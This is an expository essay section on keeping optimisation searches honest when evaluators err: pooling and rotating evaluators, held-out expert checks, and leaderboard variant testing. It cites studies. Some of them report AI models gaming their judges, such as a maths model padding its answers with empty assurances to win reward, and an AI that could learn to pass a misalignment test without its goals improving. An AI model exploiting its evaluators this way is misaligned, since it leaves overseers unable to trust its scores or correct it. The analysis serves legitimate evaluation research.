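A search could collect the missing evidence as it runs by having evaluators rate each candidate before and after seeing the critique. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which making people decide before they saw AI advice reduced over-reliance, so the first rating might protect evaluators' judgment as well as record it. If critiques lowered the ratings of unfamiliar candidates more than those of familiar ones, designers would need to develop some of the unfamiliar candidates for several more rounds, despite the critic's objections,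 to find out whether they really were worse.

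## Rotating and pooling evaluators

Another safeguard is to use several evaluators, in the hope that a picture that fools one person won't fool the next. The two main methods are pooling and rotation. In pooling, several evaluators judge the same candidates, and the search combines their ratings, usually by averaging. In rotation, one evaluator steers a round or session and another steers the next, as happened on Picbreeder whenever a visitor branched someone else's picture.

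Prompting one language model to play different personalities is a cheaper imitation of a pool of evaluators. This yields more verdicts, but they may not reflect different opinions because they all come from the same model.

### Shared and individual error

Suppose most people overrate glossy pictures at a glance, and one of them also overrates anything with a horse in it. Gloss is then a shared error and horses are an individual one. In symbols, evaluator j's error is

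E_j = C + U_j,

where C is the same for everyone and U_j belongs to that evaluator alone. If C has variance s, each U_j has variance v, and all are independent, averaging K evaluators leaves an error with variance

s + v/K.

Adding evaluators shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first as it was.

In the earlier arithmetic, with 1,000 candidates and a variance of 1 for both quality and error, the winner scored 2.29 points above its quality on average. Suppose that half of the error variance is shared, so s = v = 0.5. The winner's expected overstatement is then

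3.24 × (s + v/K) / √(1 + s + v/K),

which gives these results:

| Evaluators | Winner's quality | Overstatement | Part of overstatement from shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 2.51 | 1.67 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 2.60 | 1.43 | 1.30 |
| Unlimited | 2.65 | 1.32 | 1.32 |

Pooling three evaluators achieves almost two-thirds of the possible reduction in overstatement, but no number of evaluators can bring it below 1.32. The last column also shows a drawback of pooling. With less individual error, the search selects more strongly for the error that evaluators share, as well as for quality. If the evaluators share a preference for gloss, gloss would therefore spread slightly faster under a pool than under one person in a search that breeds from its winners.

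With rotation, each evaluator still overrates the winner of their round by 2.29 points, but half of that comes from their individual error, which the next evaluator won't repeat. If a feature is passed down for T rounds, the average error in judging it has a variance of s + v when one person judges every round and s + v/T when a new person judges each. Over ten rounds, rotation therefore reduces the effect of individual errors about inherited features as much as a pool of ten would, with a tenth of the ratings. Like pooling, it does not reduce shared errors.

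### What agreement can't reveal

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that shared errors cannot be detected from the ratings themselves without outside information or further assumptions. If three evaluators all give a picture 8, it may deserve 8, or it may deserve 5 and all three have overrated it by three points. The ratings are identical in both cases. Disagreement between evaluators measures only their individual errors, which averaging mostly removes. A search that distrusts candidates whenever evaluators disagree will therefore miss shared errors, which matter most to a pool.

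Afrin and Shihab also limit how much damage a search can do. If V is the variance of the averaged error, and extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, the winner of N candidates is overrated on average by at most

√(2 × V × ln N),

apart from any constant leniency. With ten evaluators in the example above, V is 0.55, so the limit is 1.73 for 15 candidates and 2.76 for 1,000. The winner's quality falls short of the best available candidate's by at most twice that. The limit grows slowly with the size of the search, which is reassuring.

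When each round depends on earlier scores, the limit holds only if the errors remain equally well behaved given everything that has happened so far. Breeding from overrated winners tends to break this condition, because offspring can inherit the errors.

The same work includes a small test with five model judges. A weak language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems, and the judges' average score determined which answer to keep. Together, the five judges picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did, and they overrated their choices less. But they picked a correct answer for only 10% of the problems, while about 37% had one among the 32. More elaborate ways of combining the scores did not clearly beat the plain average.

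### How much a panel is worth

If the average correlation between evaluators' errors is ρ, a panel of n evaluators carries about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In the worked example ρ is 0.5, so ten evaluators are worth 1.8 and no panel can be worth more than 2.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between the models was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member, and on two further datasets the best member beat the panel.

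Kohli's corresponding figures for people were higher, between 4.0 and 5.8. This suggests that human panels are more varied, but the comparison favours people because the study counted whatever most people said as the right answer. A mistake that most people make would therefore count as correct, so the study can't show how much error people share.

Stronger models still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers. Three leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent evaluators. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9, and adding five weaker ones raised this to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3%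 for the three leading models alone. Adding evaluators to increase independence therefore helps only if they are also accurate enough.

Varying the prompt does little to make model evaluators more independent. The main panel in Hossain and colleagues' study used five models with two prompting styles each, and errors were no more correlated within a style than across styles. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product labels for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family was more useful than adding a new prompt.

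### Searches that optimise against a panel

A panel that does well on a fixed set of examples can still fail once a search starts exploiting its mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this with preference models. They trained five small language models from scratch, identical except for the random seed, and turned each into five preference models. Panels whose members came from different base models did best. In one task, the evaluators chose among summaries of online posts, and a larger preference model was used to compare their picks with the original generator's summaries. The picks won 85.3% of the time for the average single preference model, 87.3% for a panel built from one base model, and 90% for a panel built from all five.

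Reinforcement learning exposed the errors that the panel's members shared. About 8% of the answers in the human data contained lists, but the share rose to roughly half after training against the panel. Summaries doubled in length. When the aim was factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, since a vague summary has fewer facts to get wrong. Every member rewarded these changes, so averaging could not prevent them.

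More varied evaluators failed in a similar way in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026), which trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on school maths problems. An evaluator read each solution and was asked whether the answer was correct, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "yes". When the model evaluated itself, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed with further training while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled up with empty assurances that the answer was the only logical one, or repeated the answer many times.

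Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators, the model itself and three others from different developers. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed. Because the rewards are logarithms of probabilities, one very low probability sharply lowers the average. If three evaluators give "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the average reward is −1.23, lower than the −0.69 for a solution to which all four give 0.5. A trick that failed badly on one evaluator would therefore have earned little, so the model must have found tricks that worked on most or all of them.

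Showing a single evaluator the true answers to 1% of the problems prevented most of the collapse and helped more than adding three more evaluators. The evaluators were small models, though, and stronger ones would probably be harder to fool with empty assurances.

### Strict and lenient judges

Some evaluators give higher marks than others. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) assigns judges in a fixed cycle, so that each judge scores every chatbot equally often. One judge's leniency then cancels another's strictness, and each answer still needs only one rating.

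They tested this with five chatbots that also judged each other on 80 two-part questions. Three different chatbots came first, depending on the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B tied for first in its own ranking but came last in the panel's. In simulated evaluations with five ratings per question, a single judge picked a different winner from the full panel 51% of the time. This fell to 33% with randomly assigned judges, 27% when all five judged the same answer, and 20% with the cycle.

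That makes cyclic assignment good for measuring quality efficiently, but it offers little protection against a search that exploits its evaluators. These tests used the panel's own average as the standard, so errors shared by the whole panel counted as correct. And when one evaluator judges every candidate in a round, its leniency doesn't affect the ranking.

Differences in leniency matter when evaluators divide a round between them. Suppose one evaluator adds a point to every score and another subtracts one. A picture with a quality of 6 scores 7 with the first, and a picture with a quality of 7 scores 6 with the second, so the worse picture wins. Designers can avoid this by showing each evaluator the whole round.

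### Paying for fresh evaluators

In *Boosting Interactive Evolution using Human Computation Markets*, Lehman and Miikkulainen tested a mixture of pooling and rotation with people hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In each round, five people were paid five cents each to separately rate nine pictures from 1 to 5, and the next round went to whoever took the task next. A run of ten rounds cost $2.50 in pay. Across all the experiments, 726 people completed 2,300 tasks. Of the 620 who worked on evolving images, 419 did so only once, so fatigue from repeated rounds was rarely a problem.

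In preliminary tests, averaging the five ratings worked poorly. The interesting pictures divided people, so the highest averages went to pictures that most people found tolerable. Lehman and Miikkulainen instead gave each picture offspring in proportion to how many people rated it highest. An invented example shows the difference:

| Picture | Ratings from five people | Average | Share of offspring |
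|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 | 2.6 | 40% |
| B | 1, 1, 5, 5, 1 | 2.6 | 40% |
| C | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 20% |

A search that followed the average would breed only from C, which is the favourite of one person in five.

Other people from the same website then rated the favourites from the first and last rounds. When the search had started from pictures that a program had already made fairly complex, the last round's favourites scored significantly higher. Since different people confirmed the improvement, it can't have come only from the individual errors of the people who steered the search. But the new raters also gave quick, paid judgments, so they would have shared any error that people commonly make at first glance.

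### When evaluators change together

Fresh evaluators also help less if the working conditions affect all of them in the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who rate chatbot answers under sustained stress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. They have no data from raters yet. Their argument is that such a change would survive averaging. If a share f of the ratings come from people in this state, and it raises their chance of choosing a comforting answer by δ, the overall chance rises by

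f × δ.

With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even choice becomes 53% to 47%, whether there are a hundred raters or a million. Correlated raters also provide less information than the same number of independent raters. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustrations, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1. Together they provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters.

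To look for the effect, they propose checking whether a rater's choices drift during a session or after a run of distressing material, and whether several raters drift at once. They also plan a pilot study of chatbots' answers to 200 prompts, but it can only test the measures of comforting language, not whether raters' stress caused that language.

A simpler audit is to show each evaluator a few of the same candidates early and late in a session. If tired evaluators' standards all shift in the same direction, replacing one tired evaluator with another won't help, but shorter sessions might.

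### One model with many personalities

Human evaluators are expensive, so one model could be used to imitate a group of them. *Beyond a Single Judge* (2026) points out that asking the same model repeatedly reduces random variation but doesn't represent a range of people. It proposes instead giving the model personas with different personality traits, ages and occupations.

Evidence is mixed on whether giving model judges different personalities works. In *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries* (2026), judges with different personalities scored the same response 0.4 points apart and identified different problems with it. But in *SLMJury* (2026), six personalities barely changed the accuracy of one good judge, Qwen3-14B, while a lenient personality cut a weaker model's accuracy from 86.8% to 76.6%. A personality may affect what a model focuses on more than what it judges to be true, in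 which case it would produce more varied comments without correcting many errors.

Imitating particular people is also difficult. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) gave models examples of one person's judgments and asked them to predict that person's other judgments. With eight examples, the models matched 50.1% of people's verdicts on whether answers were harmless, compared with 46.0% when the examples came from a different person. On items where at least two of three people agreed, the majority verdict matched individuals' verdicts about 80% of the time. Seeing a person's own judgments therefore helped the models, but much less than knowing the majority verdict would have.

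### Picbreeder without people

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* reports the most detailed test of rotating personalities in a search, using a rebuilt Picbreeder with vision-language models as its users. In the main experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, made all the choices. It bred pictures much as human users had. Each session started with 100 archive pictures to branch from and ran for a fixed 20 generations. Each archive came from 2,000 sessions, and the researchers repeated every setting six times.

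The researchers used automatic measures to compare the archives with the one that people had made. Recall measures how closely an archive's best matches resemble 1,824 everyday objects. Visual coverage measures how widely the pictures spread out in an image-embedding model's space. For semantic coverage, Gemini 2.5 Pro captioned each picture, and they measured how widely the captions varied in meaning.

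| Who or what chose | Recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| Chance alone | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Model, standard setting | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Model, 25% of selection steps random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| Model, all selection steps random | 0.082 | 0.610 | 0.700 |
| Model with no memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 |
| Model that remembered ten steps | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 |
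| Model that remembered the whole session | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 |
| Model with 10 personalities | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 |
| Model with 100 personalities | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 |
| Model with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |

In the standard setting, with no personality and a memory of one previous step, the model often published dozens of slight variations on one picture and kept branching from the same few favourites. Replacing a quarter of its selections with random ones increased variety without reducing recall, though the pictures became less sharp. With more randomness, recognisable objects became rarer. Even when all selections within a session were random, the model's choices of which pictures to branch from still led to a few recognisable pictures.

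Without memory, the model published duplicates. With ten steps of memory, it got stuck on particular subjects, and several archives filled up with soda cans seen from above. Giving it a memory of the whole session restored variety, but in that setting the researchers also told the model to explain how its picture differed from the archive, and that instruction may have caused the improvement.

For the personality experiments, another model wrote 1,000 short traits, such as acting like a bored teenager or looking for an image of jealousy, and each session used one at random. Ten personalities improved coverage little, because each tended to return to its own part of the archive. One was looking for the dry red of terracotta and published many almost identical red squares. With 1,000, a personality rarely found its own earlier work among the 100 pictures it was offered, so it probably had to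 build on pictures that suited other personalities.

The semantic coverage of these archives, 0.734, matched that of the human archive. But 10–20% of their pictures were busy, mostly grey patterns that nobody could interpret. Such patterns were almost absent from the other settings. The researchers liken them to adversarial attacks, inputs that exploit a model's weaknesses. They suggest that such a pattern may satisfy many personalities at once because it can be interpreted to fit each one's preferences.

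If so, the patterns distorted the measurement as well as the selection. The same model chose the pictures and wrote the captions, so semantic coverage would rise if it described each meaningless pattern differently. Visual coverage, which doesn't use captions, stayed below the human figure. Coverage was a weak measure of success in any case, since chance alone scored almost as well as the model's standard setting. The researchers found the human archive more evocative and more diverse, but no independent group of people compared the archives.

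Another important difference from the original is that Picbreeder's users could breed whatever they liked, while the model was instructed to aim for familiar objects. That instruction probably improved recall and may have discouraged abstract pictures that people would have liked.

Changing the model wasn't an easy fix either. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than its predecessor and often fixated on mushrooms. Assigning each session to a random Gemini model also gave lower recall than using Gemini 2.5 Pro throughout. Rotating among weaker or closely related evaluators can lose more in judgment than it gains in variety.

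### Averages and minorities

Lehman and Miikkulainen's divisive pictures point to the main risk of pooling, which is that averaging favours candidates nobody minds over those that divide opinion. If most evaluators also prefer the familiar, as the annotators in Zhang, Yu and colleagues' work did, pooling keeps that preference, and the majority outvotes the few who don't share it.

Suppose ten reviewers in 1980 had rated the idea of treating ulcers with antibiotics, and nine had given it a 3 while the tenth gave it a 9. Its average would be 3.6, and an acid-reducing drug that everyone rated 7 would win every round if their scores were averaged. If a randomly chosen reviewer steered each round instead, the tenth would have a 65% chance of getting at least one turn in ten rounds and could then develop the antibiotic further. The idea would have to remain available until that turn, so rotation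 needs an archive that keeps candidates the current evaluator doesn't want, as Picbreeder's did.

The same arithmetic applies to a bad idea that fools one reviewer in ten. Rotation provides no way to distinguish a minority who see merit that others miss from a minority who are mistaken. This hardly matters when people evolve pictures for enjoyment, but it does matter for research ideas. None of these studies measured how many really new candidates either method kept.

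A sensible compromise is to rotate evaluators when choosing parents and pool their judgments when choosing final results. A parent that only one evaluator favors wastes a few rounds if that evaluator is wrong, and its offspring give the others something better to judge. A mistaken final choice is harder to undo, so it is worth consulting several people at that stage, provided that nobody treats their agreement as proof that the choice is right.

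## Held-out expert checks

Pooling and rotation do not remove errors that all the evaluators share. A held-out expert check is meant to find these errors from outside the search. The expert must be better able than the search's evaluators to judge target quality, because of greater knowledge, more time, better tools or extra information. The expert's verdict must also never feed back into the search, either through a program or through a designer who hears it and changes the next run.

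A held-out expert check needs experts who have time to study the work and whose comments are not used to steer the search. A professor who glances at a research proposal for ten seconds has little advantage over anyone else, but can judge it much better after studying it for a day. If the designer then rewrites the search's instructions to suit the professor's comments, the search can exploit the professor's judgment too. The blind reviews of finished projects in Si, Hashimoto and Yang's study met both conditions.

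### Measuring, releasing and restarting

The safest use of a held-out check is to measure how much of a search's apparent progress is real. *cua-speedrun* (2026) gives a clear example, with automatic scores instead of human judges. A coding agent tried to shorten a test of AI systems that operate computers. It had to choose 32 of the test's 107 tasks and use the results on those to predict a system's score on the whole test. The agent worked with results from six systems, and the researchers withheld those from a seventh. Over 34 candidate methods, the prediction error on the six fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, which on its own would have looked like near-total success. The error on the seventh went from 3.90 to 4.00.

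A check can also act as a gate, where people release the final candidate only if the expert approves it. This leaks no information if the project ends there. But people whose candidate fails usually want to try again, and the value of the check then depends on how they do it.

A post on the AI Alignment Forum, *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, works through the arithmetic. Suppose developers have a list of ideas for training an AI, and only 10% of them produce an AI with the goals they intended. They also have a test that 90% of the good AIs pass and 90% of the bad ones fail. If they train an AI to pass the test, it will probably learn to pass without its goals improving, so the chance that it is good stays near 10%. If they instead test only finished AIs, discard any that fail and start again with another random idea, the chance that a passing AI is good is

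(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%.

The same arithmetic applies to a search for pictures or research ideas in which one run in ten ends well. About 18% of runs would pass, so it would take between five and six runs on average to get one that passes.

The benefit is much smaller if good results are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of runs end well, and those are only twice as likely to pass as the rest, a candidate that passes has about a 2% chance of being good. A commenter on the post also points out that the ideas probably succeed or fail together. Restarting a search has the same problem, because a new run with the same generator and evaluators may well exploit the evaluators in the same way. The restart also has to be fresh, because if the designer goes back to the rejected candidate and changes whatever the expert disliked, the check is now guiding the search.

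Keeping every expert verdict out of the search also has a drawback. A reply to the post, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some signals are more useful in training than held in reserve. Rentschler and Roberts's maths experiment fits this view, since giving the evaluator a small number of true answers prevented most of the collapse in accuracy. An expert with time for 100 careful judgments could use 70 in the search and hold out 30, as long as nobody counts the 70 as a check.

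### How reuse leaks information

A single pass-or-fail verdict gives a search little information. But ten verdicts have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences, and a search that reacts to them could end with a different candidate for each. At worst, chance then inflates the final candidate's score as much as it inflates the highest score among 1,024 equally good candidates, which is about 3.2 standard errors. A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score.

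*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) warned that this kind of reuse can easily lead to overfitting, in which results fit the quirks of the held-out data. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, calculate how large the effect can get. Suppose a search submits up to 50 versions of a program and hears only whether each one makes fewer errors than the best so far. With probability at least 1 − δ, a version's measured error rate is within

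√(ln(2M/δ) / (2n))

of its true error rate. Here n is the number of test items and M is the number of different sequences of answers that could have led to that version. Only one sequence leads to the first version, but about 14 million could lead to the seventh improvement. With 5,000 test items, the limit is 2.4 percentage points for the first version and 4.7 for the seventh improvement. With 50 items, which is closer to what an expert can judge carefully, the same formula gives 24 and 47 points, so it guarantees very little.

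Reusing evaluation data often does less harm than it could in the worst case. When Bertran and colleagues had AI agents build models for eight datasets, yes-or-no feedback worked about as well as full numerical scores. But when the researchers gave the agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means, that score was more than 10% better than the held-out score at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

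*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalysed many attempts to tune machine-learning programs by repeated testing. In about 60% of the attempts that found a noticeable improvement at some point, choosing settings by their validation score lost none of that improvement. In about 10% of them, the chosen settings were worse than the starting ones.

*AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments on AI agents in machine-learning competitions, where choosing the final entry by test score instead of validation score would have raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of that gain is luck, because the same test score determines the medals.

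All of these checks used automatic scores. Human experts can leak more information because they explain their judgments. A designer learns far more from "I rejected it because the ending is sentimental" than from a bare rejection.

### Twenty-seven private variants

Choosing the highest score creates a bias even if nobody changes a candidate in response to the results. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions of a chatbot, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error. Each score is right on average, but the highest of the 27 will be about 2.0 standard errors too high. If the company publishes only that score, readers will think the chatbot is better than it is.

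*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena in March 2025, just before releasing its Llama 4 models. The total was 43 when the site's separate vision leaderboard was included. The site's voters are ordinary visitors, not experts, but reporting only the best score from many variants would inflate the result with either group.

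Singh and colleagues submitted one model twice under different names to see how much luck could affect its score. (Several of them work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.) The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average.

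LMArena, which runs the site, disputes the size of the effect. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it objects that a simulation in the study showing a boost of 100 points or more assumed an arbitrary spread between the variants. LMArena puts the real boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That implies a standard error of about 5 points, which would give a boost of about 10 points for 27 equal variants. The two copies had wider margins of error, probably from fewer votes, which would explain why they suggest a boost twice as large.

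LMArena also says, correctly, that the gap between the two copies is within the expected statistical noise, but publishing only the best score exploits that noise.

Neither calculation shows how much Meta gained. Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores. Meta's variants presumably differed, so picking the highest scorer would also have helped it find a better model, which LMArena considers good. The programmer Simon Willison complains that an earlier reply from LMArena missed the main point, which is that companies could submit dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the best. This rewards gaming and hides useful information about how the others did.

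Singh and colleagues call private testing on LMArena an undisclosed privilege of a few companies. They want the site to publish every score and limit how many variants a company can test at once, perhaps to three. LMArena replies that its policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may submit variants. If a company tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena plans to mark its model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 fresh votes.

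Fresh votes remove the effect of luck but not the errors that visitors share, and style control corrects only for the features in its formula. Finding the remaining shared errors takes judges who are better placed than the voters to notice them.

Questions can leak as well as scores. Companies with models on LMArena's site can collect the prompts that visitors send. When Singh and colleagues made data from the site 70% of a model's training examples, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related set of 500 questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena points out that another model judged those answers, so the result doesn't show that human voters would have preferred them.

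### Told to look for copies

Experts can also be better placed to check outputs when they have a more specific task. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) had 13 researchers examine 50 AI-generated research documents for copying. Of these, 36 were new proposals in the researchers' own fields, generated with the system from Si, Yang and Hashimoto's study. The other 14 were published examples, four from that study and ten from a system called The AI Scientist.

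Gupta and Pruthi told the experts to presume plagiarism and search for the source. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matches one or two earlier papers step by step). A score of 4 meant that much of the method combined two or three earlier works without credit. Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism and asked the source papers' authors to confirm.

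| Score | All claims | Confirmed by the source's authors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18% | 14% |
| 4 | 18% | 10% |
| Total | 36% | 24% |

Most of the difference between the columns comes from authors who could not be reached.

One of the confirmed copies was an example that Si, Yang and Hashimoto had published. It proposed a "resonance graph" for estimating how certain a language model is, which matched an earlier paper's "weighted adjacency matrix". The original reviewers had not noticed the match. They were scoring a mix of human and AI proposals for qualities such as novelty and feasibility, and had no reason to suspect copying or search for a source.

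The system's own plagiarism filter had missed the copies too. It searches for similar papers and has a language model compare them, but removes only about 1% of proposals. To find out why such filters fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 existing papers as new proposals. Two language models recognised about 89% of the copies when they were given the source paper, but only 51% and 69% when they had to find it first. Finding the source is the hard part, and it is where an expert who knows the field and is looking for a copy has the greatest advantage.

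Experts who assume a proposal is copied could also see copying that isn't there. Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge this, and in four cases the source's authors lowered a score by two points or more. The confirmed figures include those corrections, but the source's authors may also be quick to see their own ideas in other people's work. The experts chose three of five proposals in their field, so they may have picked the ones that looked familiar.

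A larger gap is that the experts saw no human proposals. Researchers often borrow from each other, and some human proposals would surely have scored 4. If experts with the same instructions had flagged 10% of human proposals, the AI system would still look worse, but by 14 points instead of 24. Mixing in unlabeled human proposals would show the actual difference. On the other hand, the experts probably missed some copies, because no one checked the documents they had cleared.

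The instruction therefore makes the overall rate uncertain, but it has little effect on the reliability of individual findings, because anyone can compare a proposal with its alleged source. A suspicious expert is well suited to searching for copies if someone else confirms what they find.

### Trained writers and ordinary readers

Fiction has no source paper to check a judgment against, so an expert's advantage is harder to establish. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) compared the judgments of 28 trained writers, nearly all from American graduate writing programmes, with those of 131 lay readers. The writers and three AI models from 2024 had each written passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, using the same instructions and sample excerpts. In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned one of the models, GPT-4o, separately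 on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

Both groups then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The trained writers served as the expert judges but never judged their own work. The table shows how often the majority of judges preferred the human passage:

| | Experts | Lay readers | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted AI | 82.7% | 44.0% | 38.7 |
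| Quality, fine-tuned AI | 37.8% | 31.1% | 6.7 |
| Closeness to the author's style, prompted AI | 72.0% | 52.7% | 19.3 |
| Closeness to the author's style, fine-tuned AI | 18.9% | 20.0% | −1.1 |

With the prompted models, a search steered by lay readers would have kept many passages that experts judged worse than the human-written ones. After fine-tuning, experts checking the passages would have raised far fewer objections.

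The gap may not have closed as far as the table suggests. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports on the same experiment with 516 lay readers. In its analysis, experts chose the fine-tuned AI's passage for quality 58% of the time and lay readers 70% of the time, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

The groups also gave different reasons. Lay readers praised passages that flowed and were easy to follow, while experts pointed to the narrator's voice, the imagery and particular sentences. One lay reader complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were unbearably long, though Wallace was known for long sentences. That reader was poorly placed to judge the style but may have been right about what they would enjoy reading.

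### Did the writing improve?

Experts might have changed their minds because the fine-tuned passages were better, or because they no longer contained the signs of AI writing. A commercial AI detector provides clear evidence that these signs disappeared, as it flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Experts had tended to reject the passages that the detector rated most likely to be AI-written, and fine-tuning greatly weakened this pattern.

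However, some of those signs were real faults, such as clichés, and experts are right to mark a passage down for them. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between detectability and experts' preferences before fine-tuning and almost none of it afterwards. Clichés and two other features of style together accounted for about a quarter of the link, so most of it remains unexplained.

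The experts preferred the AI, and their agreement on quality rose from 0.41 to 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Losing the signs can't fully explain this, because if the experts had simply stopped being able to tell the passages apart, they should have chosen the AI about half the time and agreed with each other less. They were evidently responding to something in the text.

The experts may still have been responding to a surface feature. In a later interview, one of the writers admitted that they had looked mainly for readability and might have chosen the easier passage over the more unusual one. The task also favoured the model, which had trained on each author's complete works, while the human writers had 20 excerpts. Most likely, the writing did improve, at least in ways that show in 450 words. Asking the same experts to judge a whole chapter, and to judge it again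 a month later, would better test whether the improvement lasts.

Fine-tuning used the authors' books, not the experts' verdicts, so no information from the check had leaked into the generator. A check that works well on one generator can therefore fail on the next, even if nobody misuses it. Designers should retest the check on known good and bad examples whenever the generator changes.

### Vetoes for faults and vetoes on merit

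The experts may have agreed only because they had learned the same taste. Chakrabarty and Dhillon describe how American writing programmes moved from the slogan "Show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s to "Find your voice" in the 1960s. Graduates of the two periods would probably have approved different stories, though each group might have agreed among themselves. Expert reviewers in Boudreau and colleagues' research grant competition gave lower scores to the most novel proposals. If a search can release only what such experts like, a held-out check will make its results less varied, just as an evaluator inside the search would.

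The risk depends on the grounds on which experts are allowed to reject a candidate. To veto it for a demonstrable fault, such as a copied method, a fabricated quotation or a program that deletes the user's files, an expert must have evidence that someone else can check. Experts can veto a candidate on merit just because they find it dull, ugly or unpromising.

The difference grows when several experts each hold a veto. Suppose each of three experts independently rejects 5% of good unfamiliar candidates when checking only for faults, and 40% when judging merit. Then 0.95³, or 86%, of these candidates survive all three fault vetoes, but only 0.6³, or 22%, survive three merit vetoes. If a candidate instead needs only one of the three experts to support it on merit, 1 − 0.4³, or 94%, survive. That rule would also let through more bad candidates, so it makes most sense after the fault checks.

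Fault checks work better with specific questions, at least for model judges. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models notice when a medical note omits something from the consultation. Across eight designs, the judges scored a note with an added or altered fact below the correct version 79–94% of the time. When a fact was missing, they scored the note lower only 50–63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

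Listing the facts in the conversation and checking each one against the note worked better. One such method caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. The detection rate is still low, but each flag included the missing fact, so a doctor could check it. Fox and colleagues also set aside 151 test pairs before they began optimising their prompts, so the prompts were not tuned on the pairs used for the final measurement.

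An idea can have a fault and still have merit. In the plagiarism study, a score of 5 means a fault that anyone can confirm by reading the source. A score of 4 means an uncredited combination of earlier methods. The missing credit is a fault, but the combination might still be new and useful, so the expert should ask for the citations and keep the idea under consideration.
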